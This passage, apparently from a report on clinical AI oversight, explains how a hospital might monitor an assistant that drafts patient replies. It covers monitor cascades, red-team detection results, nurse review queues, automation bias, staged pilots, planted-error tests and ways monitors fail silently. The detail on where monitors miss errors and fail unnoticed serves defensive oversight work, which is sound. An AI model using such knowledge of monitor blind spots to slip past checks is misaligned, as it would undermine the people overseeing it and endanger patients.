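| Cascade of probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The final system thus had an overhead of 3.5%, compared with 150% for the single classifier. The formula for compute explains much of the saving. In the cascade of two classifiers, the first was about a third the size of the second, which read about 10% of traffic. If one reading by the larger classifier takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes 1/3 + 0.10, or 0.43, per exchange, and the first stage accounts for more than three-quarters of that. A probe takes almost no compute and escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to roughly 0.055,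 about an eighth as much. Part of the saving relative to the single classifier came from a newer classifier and a more efficient pipeline, which on their own reduced compute by a factor of three.

The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which the system scored real traffic alongside the existing safeguards. At these rates, 20,000 exchanges would lead to about 1,100 escalations and 10 refusals. The refusal rate is about a third higher than the single classifier's, and it includes any correct refusals, so it isn't strictly a false alarm rate.

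The evidence on detection is less certain. Testers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious weakness, while testers of the single classifier found two in 226,000 attempts. These are too few weaknesses to show that the cascade is safer, but there is no sign that it is worse. In a separate test on recorded attacks, the probe and the classifier agreed less than two classifiers did, and combining them stopped more attacks than either did alone. This supports pairing checks that work in different ways.

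The hospital should adopt the cascade but not necessarily the probe. If a probe missed a real drug at the wrong dose, the draft would never reach the second check. A small verifier that reads the patient's record and a simple program that compares doses would together make a better first stage. The cascade should escalate a draft if either one finds a problem.

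## Sending flagged responses to human reviewers

Even a cascade that meets the hospital's specification leaves 378 flagged drafts a day. The hospital plans for a nurse to approve or rewrite each one within 30 minutes. This protects patients only if the nurses have enough time and notice the errors.

### What to do with a flagged draft

The hospital has four main options after a flag.

| Response | Suitable when | Main risk |
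|---|---|---|
| Hold the draft until a nurse approves it | An error could cause serious harm and the patient can wait | Delay |
| Send a fixed, approved message instead | The patient may need help at once, or no nurse is free | The message doesn't answer the question |
| Send the draft with a warning | The patient can easily check the doubtful point | The patient ignores the warning |
| Send the draft and review it later | Harm would develop slowly and a correction could prevent it | The patient acts before the correction arrives |

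Drafts about drugs, test results and symptoms should wait for a nurse to review them, because a correction can't undo a dose that the patient has already taken. A warning leaves the checking to the patient, so it suits a clinic's opening hours, which anyone can confirm by phone, better than an insulin dose, which few patients can judge. General advice about exercise can be sent first and reviewed later, because a day's delay in correcting a mistake rarely matters.

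### When a person should decide

Review is worthwhile when the expected harm of sending a draft unchecked exceeds the cost of review plus the harm from the reviewer's own errors. In symbols, the hospital should defer to a person when

pH > r + pmH + (1 − p)sh.

Here p is the probability that the draft is bad, H is the harm a bad draft would do, and r is the cost of a review. The reviewer misses a share m of bad drafts and spoils a share s of sound ones, and each spoiled draft causes harm h.

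Suppose the harm from one bad draft equals the cost of 40 reviews. If reviewers make no mistakes, the hospital should send them any draft with more than a 2.5% chance of being bad. If they miss 20% of bad drafts, the threshold rises to 3.1%. If they also turn 1% of sound drafts into equally harmful ones, it rises to 4.3%. Less accurate reviewers should receive fewer drafts because each review prevents less harm.

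People can do worse than a model they are supposed to check. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to a language model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so those with access gained little of its advantage.

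In learning to defer, a program learns a rule for when to pass a case to a person, using past cases that record the model's answer, the person's answer and the correct one. It then sends each new case to whichever of the two is likely to do better. This can differ from deferring the model's least confident answers, because some questions are hard for people too. Some methods train the model and the rule together, while others leave the model unchanged, which would suit a hospital that can't retrain its supplier's model. Most research considers one model and one person, with the rule learned from a fixed set of labelled cases, according to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026).

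*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the queue of questions waiting for human review when deciding whether to defer an answer. Its rule compares the expected cost of the model's error with the cost of review, including the delay that one more case causes for later ones. In the experiments, a wrong answer cost 1 unit, a review cost 0.25, and each waiting question cost 0.03 per time step. With these costs, even when the queue was empty, the paper's formula justified deferring an answer only if its chance of being right was about 69% or less. As the queue grew, this cutoff fell and the rule deferred fewer answers.

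The system also has to learn how accurate the model is at each level of confidence, and it sees the truth only for answers it defers. If a few early reviews go well by chance, it may stop deferring and never discover its mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a deliberately low estimate of accuracy. If all n reviewed answers at some confidence level were right, the estimate is

exp(−(ln T + ln ln T)/n),

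where T is the total number of questions the system will handle. With 100,000 questions, 20 correct answers out of 20 give an estimate of only 50%. After 39 out of 39, it passes the 69% cutoff, and the system stops deferring answers at that level.

The researchers tested this on questions from two maths collections and a medical exam. Small Qwen models answered each question 20 times, and the share of matching answers served as the confidence level. This share was nearly useless on the medical questions, where the two models in the main tests were right only 79% and 68% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed. A rule that treated the share as the true probability of a correct answer did well on maths, but on the medical questions it had 20 to 65 times the avoidable cost of the best learning method. The hospital should therefore check any confidence score against its own graded drafts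 before using it as 1 − p.

The method would need changes before a hospital could use it. It assumes that reviewers are always right and that the model's accuracy stays the same. Once the system stops deferring at some confidence level, it gets no more labels at that level, so it could miss a change in accuracy after a model update. The hospital's random audits would supply those labels. When the queue is full, the method sends the model's answer unchecked, but the hospital could send a fixed message instead.

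### How long patients wait

The lower of the two thresholds considered earlier would flag 1,150 drafts a day, which would take 57.5 hours to review at three minutes each. Six nurses working ten hours each would have 60 hours, but that may not be enough to prevent backlogs. Drafts arrive at irregular times, so nurses are sometimes idle and sometimes behind, and they can't use idle time to review drafts that haven't arrived yet.

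Consider one nurse who can review μ = 20 drafts an hour, while λ drafts arrive each hour at random. If review times also vary randomly around three minutes, the mean wait before a review begins is

W = λ/(μ(μ − λ)).

At 18 arrivals an hour, the average wait is 18/(20 × 2) = 0.45 hours, or 27 minutes. At 19, it is 57 minutes. If every review took exactly three minutes, the waits would be half as long but would still roughly double between 18 and 19 arrivals an hour.

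Most of this added delay falls on other patients. With 18 arrivals an hour, patients together wait 18 × 27 minutes, or about 8 hours, for each hour the service runs. With 19 arrivals, they wait about 18 hours. One more flag an hour therefore adds about ten hours of waiting, which is why Saketos and colleagues count the effect on later cases as a drawback of deferral.

The hospital also has its 30-minute limit. The probability that a draft takes longer than t hours, including the review itself, is

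e^(−(μ − λ)t).

If 18 drafts arrived each hour, 37% would be finished more than half an hour after arriving. For the nurse to finish 95% within half an hour, only about 14 could arrive each hour, and the nurse would be busy 70% of the time.

A shared queue works better than a separate one for each nurse, because each draft goes to the first nurse who is free. The table is based on all flags arriving during a ten-hour day.

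| Flags a day | Nurses | Share of time busy | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 378 | 2 | 95% | 25 minutes |
| 378 | 3 | 63% | 1 minute |
| 1,150 | 6 | 96% | 11 minutes |
| 1,150 | 7 | 82% | 1 minute |

These are long-run averages, so waits would be shorter on a day that starts without a backlog. Even so, the hospital should clearly pay for the third or seventh nurse.

### Setting the threshold from capacity

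The hospital can also base the threshold on how many drafts its staff can review, which requires no graded drafts. Three nurses can review 600 drafts in ten hours. If the hospital plans for them to be busy 80% of the time, they can handle 480 flags a day with a mean wait of about three minutes. That is 2.4% of all drafts, so the hospital would set the threshold at the score that 2.4% of recent drafts exceed.

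The hospital still has to measure how many bad drafts the monitor misses because they score below the threshold. If it misses more than 20 a day, the hospital needs more nurses or a better monitor.

The hospital should flag every draft that scores above a fixed threshold, rather than the 480 highest-scoring drafts each day. If a model update doubled the number of bad drafts, a daily quota would still flag 480 and miss many of the additional bad ones. With a fixed threshold, the number of flags would rise and staff would notice.

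### Which drafts to review first

If drafts have already gone out, nurses should first review those with the highest expected harm, pH (the probability of an error times its harm). A draft that has a 5% chance of an error with harm equivalent to 200 reviews has an expected harm of 10. Nurses should review it before a draft that has a 60% chance of an error with harm equivalent to five reviews, for an expected harm of 3, even though the second draft is more likely to be wrong.

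Errors in a held draft can't harm anyone, but the patient still needs an answer. Nurses should rank these drafts by how much harm a delay could do. A question about tonight's insulin should come before one about next month's travel vaccines, whatever their scores. To keep minor questions from waiting indefinitely, the system could move any draft to the front after 20 minutes.

### Planning for surges

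Suppose 160 of the day's 378 flags arrive in the first two hours. Three nurses together can review 60 drafts an hour but receive 80, so they have a backlog of about 40 by the end of the second hour. A draft flagged then would wait 40 minutes. Flags arrive at about 27 an hour for the rest of the day, so the nurses need more than an hour to clear the backlog.

The hospital should decide in advance what to do when the queue grows. It could call in a fourth nurse when 15 drafts are waiting, and send fixed messages in place of newly flagged drafts when 25 are waiting. The replaced drafts would stay in the queue so a nurse can answer properly later. The hospital should not raise the flagging threshold to shorten the queue, because a surge may mean the assistant has started making more mistakes.

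### How well people catch errors

A monitor that meets the specification sends 180 bad drafts a day to the nurses and misses 20. If the nurses approve 20% of those 180 by mistake, another 36 reach patients, bringing the total to 56. The hospital therefore needs to set a limit on misses by the monitor and reviewers combined.

One reason for such mistakes is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, along with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

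| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group lost almost half its accuracy. The researchers simulated the AI, so the results show how people respond to wrong advice but not how often a real product would mislead them.

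Doctors make similar mistakes with language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 44 physicians to two groups. Both groups diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, but one group's advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. That group scored 73.3% and the other scored 84.9%, although all the physicians had been trained in AI. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

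Experience also seems to protect reviewers against automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a randomised simulation in which 20 residents at two levels of training assessed breast imaging cases. Those with more training were much less prone to automation bias (odds ratio 0.09), though the sample was small and the residents read descriptions instead of images. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that juniors and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people rely on an algorithm more when its output is hard to verify.

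*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more reassuring result from a trial in real clinics, which looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who received the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, and the two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans didn't differ significantly. But those doctors also examined the patients themselves. A nurse who approves a draft has only the message, the record and the draft, so the hospital's situation is probably closer to the experiments with written cases.

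People also miss more errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

The effect may not be the same for reading medical advice as for searching images, but a similar one would matter to the hospital. If the monitor met its specification, nearly half of the drafts in the nurses' queue would be bad, compared with 14% at the lower threshold. Only 1% of the drafts in the random audits would be bad. If auditors missed 30% of those, they would report 140 bad drafts a day instead of 200, and the hospital would think its assistant was safer than it is.

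A second reviewer can catch some of these misses. If two nurses each missed 20% of bad drafts independently, only 4% would get past both. But they may overlook the same persuasive mistakes, and they may disagree about which replies are harmful, as the raters in Oladimeji and colleagues' study did. Double review of every flag would also add 19 hours of work a day. The hospital could instead have a second nurse independently review 5% of flagged drafts, about 19 a day. Their disagreements would help show where the hospital's written rule is unclear, though the nurses could agree and both be wrong.

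### Helping reviewers catch more

The review screen should show why the monitor flagged the draft. A general explanation may not help, because *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. The hospital should show the nurse evidence that is quick to check, such as "draft: 100 mg; record: 50 mg", with a link to the entry. The nurse may still correct the dose and overlook a second mistake, so the screen could ask for a separate confirmation that the rest of the draft is sound.

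Another remedy is to have the nurse read the patient's message and medical record and write down the right dose or level of urgency before seeing the draft, then compare the two. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested similar measures, including asking for the person's own decision first, with 199 people who made decisions about food with AI advice. Together, the measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best.

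An independent judgment also takes time. If it doubled review time for all 378 flags, nurses would need about 38 hours a day instead of 19. The hospital should probably require it only for high-risk drugs and possible emergencies. In audits, clinicians should not see whether the monitor flagged a draft, because the absence of a flag could make them less careful.

The hospital can also insert drafts with known errors into the queue. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and then tells the screener whether they spotted it. The inserted images measure how often screeners catch threats, make threats less rare, and allow immediate feedback. *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) found that short periods of practice with frequent targets and full feedback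 reduced misses when targets became rare again.

If the hospital inserted 20 such drafts a day, it would have 100 results after five days and would use about an hour of nursing time a day. If nurses caught 85 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate would be roughly 77% to 91%. The inserted drafts should resemble past errors that were hard to notice. They should also have no real recipient, so that an approved one can't reach a patient. Errors are already common in the flagged queue, so inserting more there would mainly help measure how many nurses catch. In the audits, inserted errors would also help keep clinicians alert.

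### Utah's prescribing pilot

Operators often want to reduce human review once a system has a good record. Utah is testing this with an AI system from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments to adults. The one-year pilot began on October 5, 2026. The system can choose only from approved topical treatments, and it doesn't treat severe acne.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription in advance for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand.

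The first stage can reveal common problems but not rare ones. Even if physicians noticed every mistake, there would be about a 5% chance of finding no errors in 100 patients if 3% of prescriptions were wrong, or in 600 patients if 0.5% were wrong. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations, but automation bias can increase agreement if clinicians see the recommendation first.

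An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, has a similar design. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires physicians to review renewals in advance for 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000. They then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists measures such as the rate at which physicians agree with the AI, but the review protocol doesn't specify what rate the system must reach before review loosens, or when stricter review should return.

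The state can also change or cancel the pilot if the system misses safety benchmarks, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*. The office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, states that after about three months, physicians were still approving every renewal, and the company had rated none of its reported disagreements with them as worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board nevertheless signed a letter of concern, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The advocacy group Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review under such designs becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

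### Tightening review after an error

Factories have long used inspection plans that can return to stricter checking. In a plan for continuous production that Harold Dodge of Bell Telephone Laboratories published in 1943, inspectors check every item until they find i in a row without defects, then check only a fraction f chosen at random. As soon as they find a defect, they return to checking every item.

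If a share p of items is defective and q = 1 − p, each period of full inspection lasts an average of

u = (1 − qⁱ)/(pqⁱ) items,

and each period of sampling lasts an average of

v = 1/(fp) items.

The average share inspected is therefore (u + fv)/(u + v). The table shows how this would work for prescriptions if physicians reviewed every one until 100 in a row were sound and then sampled 5%.

| Wrong prescriptions | Average share reviewed |
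|---|---|
| 1% | 13% |
| 2% | 28% |
| 5% | 90% |

Under Dodge's plan, a worse system automatically gets more review, whereas a fixed weekly sample stays the same until someone changes it. This is a strong reason to add a return rule to staged pilots. However, the plan assumes that inspectors recognise every defect. If physicians overlooked half of the wrong prescriptions, a system with a 5% error rate would get about 40% review instead of 90%.

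The hospital could use such a plan for drafts that its monitor doesn't flag. Nurses would have to approve every draft in a category, such as vaccination, until 300 in a row were sound. They would then check a random 5%, and return to full review after any serious error. If 0.1% of the drafts were bad, nurses would reach 300 sound drafts in a row after about 350 on average. If 1% were bad, they would need about 1,900. A busy category could receive that many within days, so the return to full review is essential because even a category with too many errors would sometimes pass by luck.

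### What European law requires

Hospitals in the European Union may also have legal duties. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The people in charge must be able to:

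- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

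These duties don't apply yet because an amendment postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including emergency patient triage, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already need outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. Whether the hospital's assistant falls into either group depends on its intended purpose, so the hospital should settle this with its supplier before the earlier date.

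Article 14 sets no maximum workload or miss rate for reviewers. But if the hospital gave one nurse all 1,150 flags from the lower threshold in a ten-hour shift, the nurse would have about 31 seconds for each, and the hospital would find it hard to argue that this was effective oversight.

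## Testing the monitor before launch and in service

The hospital has to test the monitor and the nurses together before anyone can judge whether its oversight is effective. It should run five kinds of test, starting with those that pose no risk to patients.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past drafts | Detection and false alarm rates on graded cases | Faults in live connections, or new kinds of message |
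| Silent running | Alarm volume, delays and failures on live data | How nurses respond to alarms |
| Planted faults | Whether the monitor catches known kinds of error, even rare ones | How often those errors occur, or errors nobody thought of |
| Limited launch | Whether the monitor and nurses work together | Very rare errors, or surges at full volume |
| Regular retesting | Whether earlier results still hold | New kinds of error, unless fresh audits supply them |

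### Replay and silent running

A replay takes little time, and staff can repeat it at every threshold they are considering. But it can make the monitor look more accurate than it is. For example, if a pharmacist corrected a patient's record on Tuesday, a replay of Monday's draft may use the corrected record and catch an error that the live monitor would have missed.

In silent running, or shadow mode, the monitor scores live traffic but nobody acts on its alarms. This can expose serious problems. *Artificial intelligence for vascular minimally invasive surgery* describes a clinical model studied by Kwong and colleagues. Its AUROC was 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than guessing, in its first silent trial. After the team fixed the problems, the model reached 0.85 and 0.91 on two more silent datasets.

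*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a small monitor that checks the output of a system of AI agents for made-up content. On its first silent run, it wrongly flagged the star ratings from about ten sources as suspicious repetition. Wu fixed the rule that day, and the monitor then raised no alarms for 26 days.

Running the monitor silently leaves patients unprotected if the assistant is already sending replies. The hospital should therefore run the assistant silently too, while staff write the replies as before. This tests speed, data compatibility and accuracy on incoming cases, but *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that it can't directly establish any effect on clinicians' workload.

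*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) adds that a successful silent trial isn't enough to justify going live, and calls for acceptance criteria and rollback procedures at each step. Wu set three criteria before looking at the silent data: no unfixed pattern of false alarms, either a confirmed detection or no alarms at all, and almost no computation on quiet days. Setting criteria in advance is good practice, but a monitor that had stopped working would have met all three, so the hospital should also require its monitor to catch planted errors during the silent period.

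### How navigation engineers test for rare misses

In *Testing Continuity and Integrity for Advanced RAIM and Similar Systems*, Blanch, Walter and Liu explain draft tests for satellite receivers that give aircraft horizontal guidance. The probability of hazardously misleading information must be at most 1 in 10 million per hour. Testing this directly would take more than 300 million simulated hours.

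Nearly all of that risk comes from satellite faults, so the engineers make faults about 830 times as common in the simulation and raise the limit by the same factor, to 8.3 in 100,000. Each trial has four steps:

1. Draw a fault at random, using the increased probabilities.
2. Simulate an hour of satellite measurements that contain the fault.
3. Calculate the position and the receiver's bound on its error at each moment.
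4. Count the trial as failed if the true error ever exceeds the bound without an alert.

The faults are close to the worst case for the receiver. The most dangerous fault size differs between designs, so each fault grows steadily to 1.5 times the error bound, passing through many sizes.

The number of trials depends on two risks. The test may fail equipment that just meets the limit, or pass equipment that is twice as bad. If p is the permitted probability of a failed trial, the test needs

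n = (√2 z₂ + z₁)² / p

trials, where z₁ and z₂ are the standard normal values for the risks of failing good equipment and passing bad equipment. The engineers set both risks at 1%, so both values are 2.33 and n is about 380,000. A receiver passes with up to 45 failed trials. One that just meets the limit would fail about 32 on average, and one twice as bad would fail about 63. The cutoff of 45 is about 2.33 standard deviations from each.

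The hospital can use the same formula. To test for a miss rate of 10%, it needs 316 planted bad drafts and can accept up to 45 misses. A monitor that misses 10% would pass at least 99% of the time, and one that misses 20% would fail at least 99% of the time.

A smaller test allows no misses. It uses the formula for the minimum size of a calibration set, solved for the miss rate p instead of the number of cases n. If the monitor catches all n planted drafts, the upper bound on its miss rate at 95% confidence is

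p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If the monitor has no misses in 30 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 10%, and with none in 300 trials it is about 1%. A single miss in n trials raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

This test needs only 29 bad drafts, but it often fails good monitors. A monitor that misses only 5% of bad drafts, half the hospital's limit, has a 23% chance of catching all 29. The hospital should use the 316-draft test to decide whether to launch, and keep the smaller one for quick checks.

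### Planted errors that are too easy

These bounds apply only to errors like the planted ones. Wu wrote a monitor's rules from past incidents, and the monitor caught all six known failures like these in a test set but none of four new kinds of failure. Wu also labelled 24 past incidents and found that 16 had left no sign in the output that this kind of monitor could detect.

The hospital should base some planted errors on real ones from audits and ask clinicians who did not build the monitor to write others. It can imitate the growing fault by planting doses that are 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% too high, to find the size of error at which detection begins. Wrong advice about chest pain has no such scale, so clinicians have to choose several versions. The planted errors are too easy to detect if they get much higher verifier scores than the real errors found in audits.

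Stream-level charts also need to be tested with planted faults. In a replay, staff can increase the share of bad drafts from 1% to 2% and check how long the CUSUM chart takes to raise an alarm.

### Limited launch and retesting

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends limited rollouts with stopping criteria set in advance. The hospital could start with a clinic that receives 1,000 messages a day. It could go back to running the monitor silently if more than 5% of flagged drafts wait over 30 minutes or if a missed error seriously harms a patient.

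Two weeks at this clinic would produce 14,000 drafts. Even if clinicians read all of them and found no fatal error, the true rate could be as high as 3/14,000, or about 1 in 4,700. At full volume, that would be four fatal errors a day. An uneventful launch is therefore weak evidence of safety. Wu's monitor raised no alarms in its first 12 days of live operation, so Wu reported its precision as undefined.

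After launch, the hospital should repeat the planted-error test whenever it recalibrates, and perhaps monthly, though Rao and colleagues list the best monitoring frequency as an open question. Some planted errors should be new each time, since staff may have tuned the monitor to the old ones.

Staff should also switch off each check, one at a time, and confirm that the errors it is meant to catch now get through. Wu does this because 67 checks in the same system had run for months without testing anything.

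A monitor that has been adjusted to reduce false alarms needs to be tested again for missed problems. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coaching tool whose safety monitor unnecessarily sent users with panic-like symptoms to crisis services. The team adjusted the thresholds, then checked that the monitor still detected genuine concerns.

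### Finding misses among unflagged drafts

At the lower of the hospital's two thresholds, the monitor flags 1,150 drafts a day, 160 of them bad, and misses 40 bad drafts among the 18,850 it doesn't flag. If it missed 400 instead, the detection rate would be 29% rather than 80%, but the nurses would see the same queue.

Complaints won't fill the gap, because many patients can't tell when a dose is wrong. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) likewise says that user complaints and reports of serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own.

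The hospital has to audit unflagged drafts. If clinicians grade 200 of them at random each day, they will find an average of

200 × 40/18,850 = 0.42 misses,

or one about every 2.4 days. On about two days in three they will find none. A day without a miss means little, since by the 3/n rule up to 1.5% of unflagged drafts, or about 280 a day, could still be bad.

Scult and colleagues combine random and targeted audits. A language model scores every conversation with their company's tool, about 350,000 in total. Clinicians review low-scoring and unusually long conversations at higher rates, along with a random sample of unflagged ones. They confirmed problems about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones.

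That ratio shows that the scores help, but not that they catch most problems. If the model flagged a tenth of conversations, for example, a ratio of four would mean it caught only about 31% of the poor ones. In the hospital example, flagged drafts are about 66 times as likely to be bad as unflagged ones. An estimated miss rate would be more informative than the ratio. Three of the paper's five authors work for the company.

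### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Targeted audits can also estimate the miss rate, as long as the hospital knows each draft's chance of selection. Each bad draft that clinicians find counts as 1 divided by that chance:

estimated misses = Σ 1/πᵢ,

where πᵢ is the probability of selecting bad draft i. A draft with a 1 in 170 chance therefore stands for 170 drafts.

Suppose 1,850 unflagged drafts a day score just below the threshold and 17,000 score lower. Clinicians audit 100 from each group daily for 30 days.

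| Score | Chance of selection | Weight | Bad drafts found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 100/1,850 | 18.5 | 48 | 888 |
| Lower | 100/17,000 | 170 | 2 | 340 |

The total is 1,228 misses in 30 days, or about 41 a day. Without the weights, the estimate from 50 bad drafts in 6,000 audits would be 157 a day, almost four times too high.

This design finds about 50 misses in a month, compared with 13 for a simple random audit, so staff have more examples to learn from. The estimate of daily misses improves less. If 30 of the 40 daily misses are near the threshold, its standard error falls from about 11 misses a day to 9. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring group, where each miss found adds so much to the estimate. If the hospital put 180 of its 200 daily audits near the threshold, the standard error would rise to 17, worse than with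 random sampling.

The hospital also has to correct for errors that auditors miss. If test cases show that auditors catch 80% of bad drafts, the estimate rises from 41 to 51. These audits should stay separate from the random ones that feed the CUSUM, which assumes that every draft has the same chance of selection. The extra audits would take ten hours of clinicians' time a day, so the hospital could limit them to the first month after launch and after each recalibration.

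### Results by patient group, language and topic

An average can hide misses in a small group as well as false alarms. Suppose 10 of the day's 200 bad drafts are in Spanish and the monitor catches none of them. If it still catches 80% of the rest, its overall detection rate falls only from 80% to 76%. The random audit of unflagged drafts would find a missed Spanish draft about every nine days.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that the quality of LLM judges may vary between patient subgroups and institutions. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* lists how to audit subgroups with sparse or delayed labels among the questions that still need research.

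Planted errors are a practical place to start, because the hospital can write as many as it needs for each group. Thirty planted errors in Spanish would have exposed this failure at once. The hospital should report results by patient group, language and topic, and give the number of cases beside each rate, since zero misses in 12 cases is consistent with a miss rate of up to 22%. Testing many groups raises the chance of a false alarm, so staff should repeat a failed test on new cases before concluding that the monitor has a problem with that group.

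### When the monitor itself fails

A monitor that has stopped working looks the same as one with nothing to report. Wu logged ten silent failures of the monitor. In one, the program never loaded the setting meant to turn on live alarms. In another, reports labelled alarms as affecting quality scores, but the scores didn't change. People found these faults through audits and by checking the setting before they used it. Shutting down the host computer also shut down the watchdog program meant to detect outages.

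A heartbeat check, which should run on a separate machine, looks for a regular signal from the monitor and raises an alarm if the signal stops. A signal that only shows the program is running would not have revealed either of Wu's first two faults, so the hospital should test the whole path from draft to queue. Every five minutes, a program could submit one draft with a wrong dose and one sound draft, both for an invented patient, and check that only the first reaches a test copy of the nurses' queue. Staff should also compare the number of drafts sent with the number scored, and treat any draft without a score as flagged.

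The hospital must decide in advance whether the assistant stops or continues when the monitor is down. If drafts arrive evenly over a ten-hour day, a one-hour outage affects 2,000 of them, about 20 of which are bad. If the assistant continues, all the bad drafts go out instead of the usual four. If it stops, 2,000 patients wait, and seven nurses can review only about 140 drafts in that hour.

While the monitor is down, messages about drugs, symptoms and test results should get the fixed, approved reply, but drafts about opening hours can still go out. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, oversight is meaningful only if clinicians can proceed safely when a system is unavailable. The hospital should practise for an outage during the limited launch by switching the monitor off.

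### How often hospitals monitor clinical AI

Published evidence of monitoring is scarce. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. A hospital may monitor a system without describing the monitoring in a paper, so Yesil's conclusion that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent" goes too far.

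A broader search by El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, also found little. It covered four databases up to February 2026 and found 18 studies of clinical AI after its development, mostly in high-income countries and weighted towards radiology. Only some of them covered monitoring in live use. The search did not systematically cover preprints or company documents, where accounts like that of Scult and colleagues may appear. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) had already described the evidence on specific methods as "sparse and heterogeneous".

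Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found huge variation in how researchers run silent trials and what they measure. Some hospitals use these trials well. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that an AI system in Britain's National Health Service first ran in shadow mode, and that the team used the results to configure it and prepare its safety case.

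Central reviewers may also struggle to keep up with what staff build. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes a tool that clinicians used to write 752 tasks for a language model and run them 15,322 times. Two tasks completed central review for use across the organisation. The system logged the use of the others and clinicians evaluated the outputs, so those tasks may still have had some supervision.

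Evidence on patients' health is rarer still. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices cleared or approved in the United States to registered prospective trials. Three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. This evidence concerns devices rather than monitors, but the hospital has the same gap in its evidence. A low miss rate would show that its monitor catches bad drafts, but not that its patients are healthier than if staff wrote the replies.
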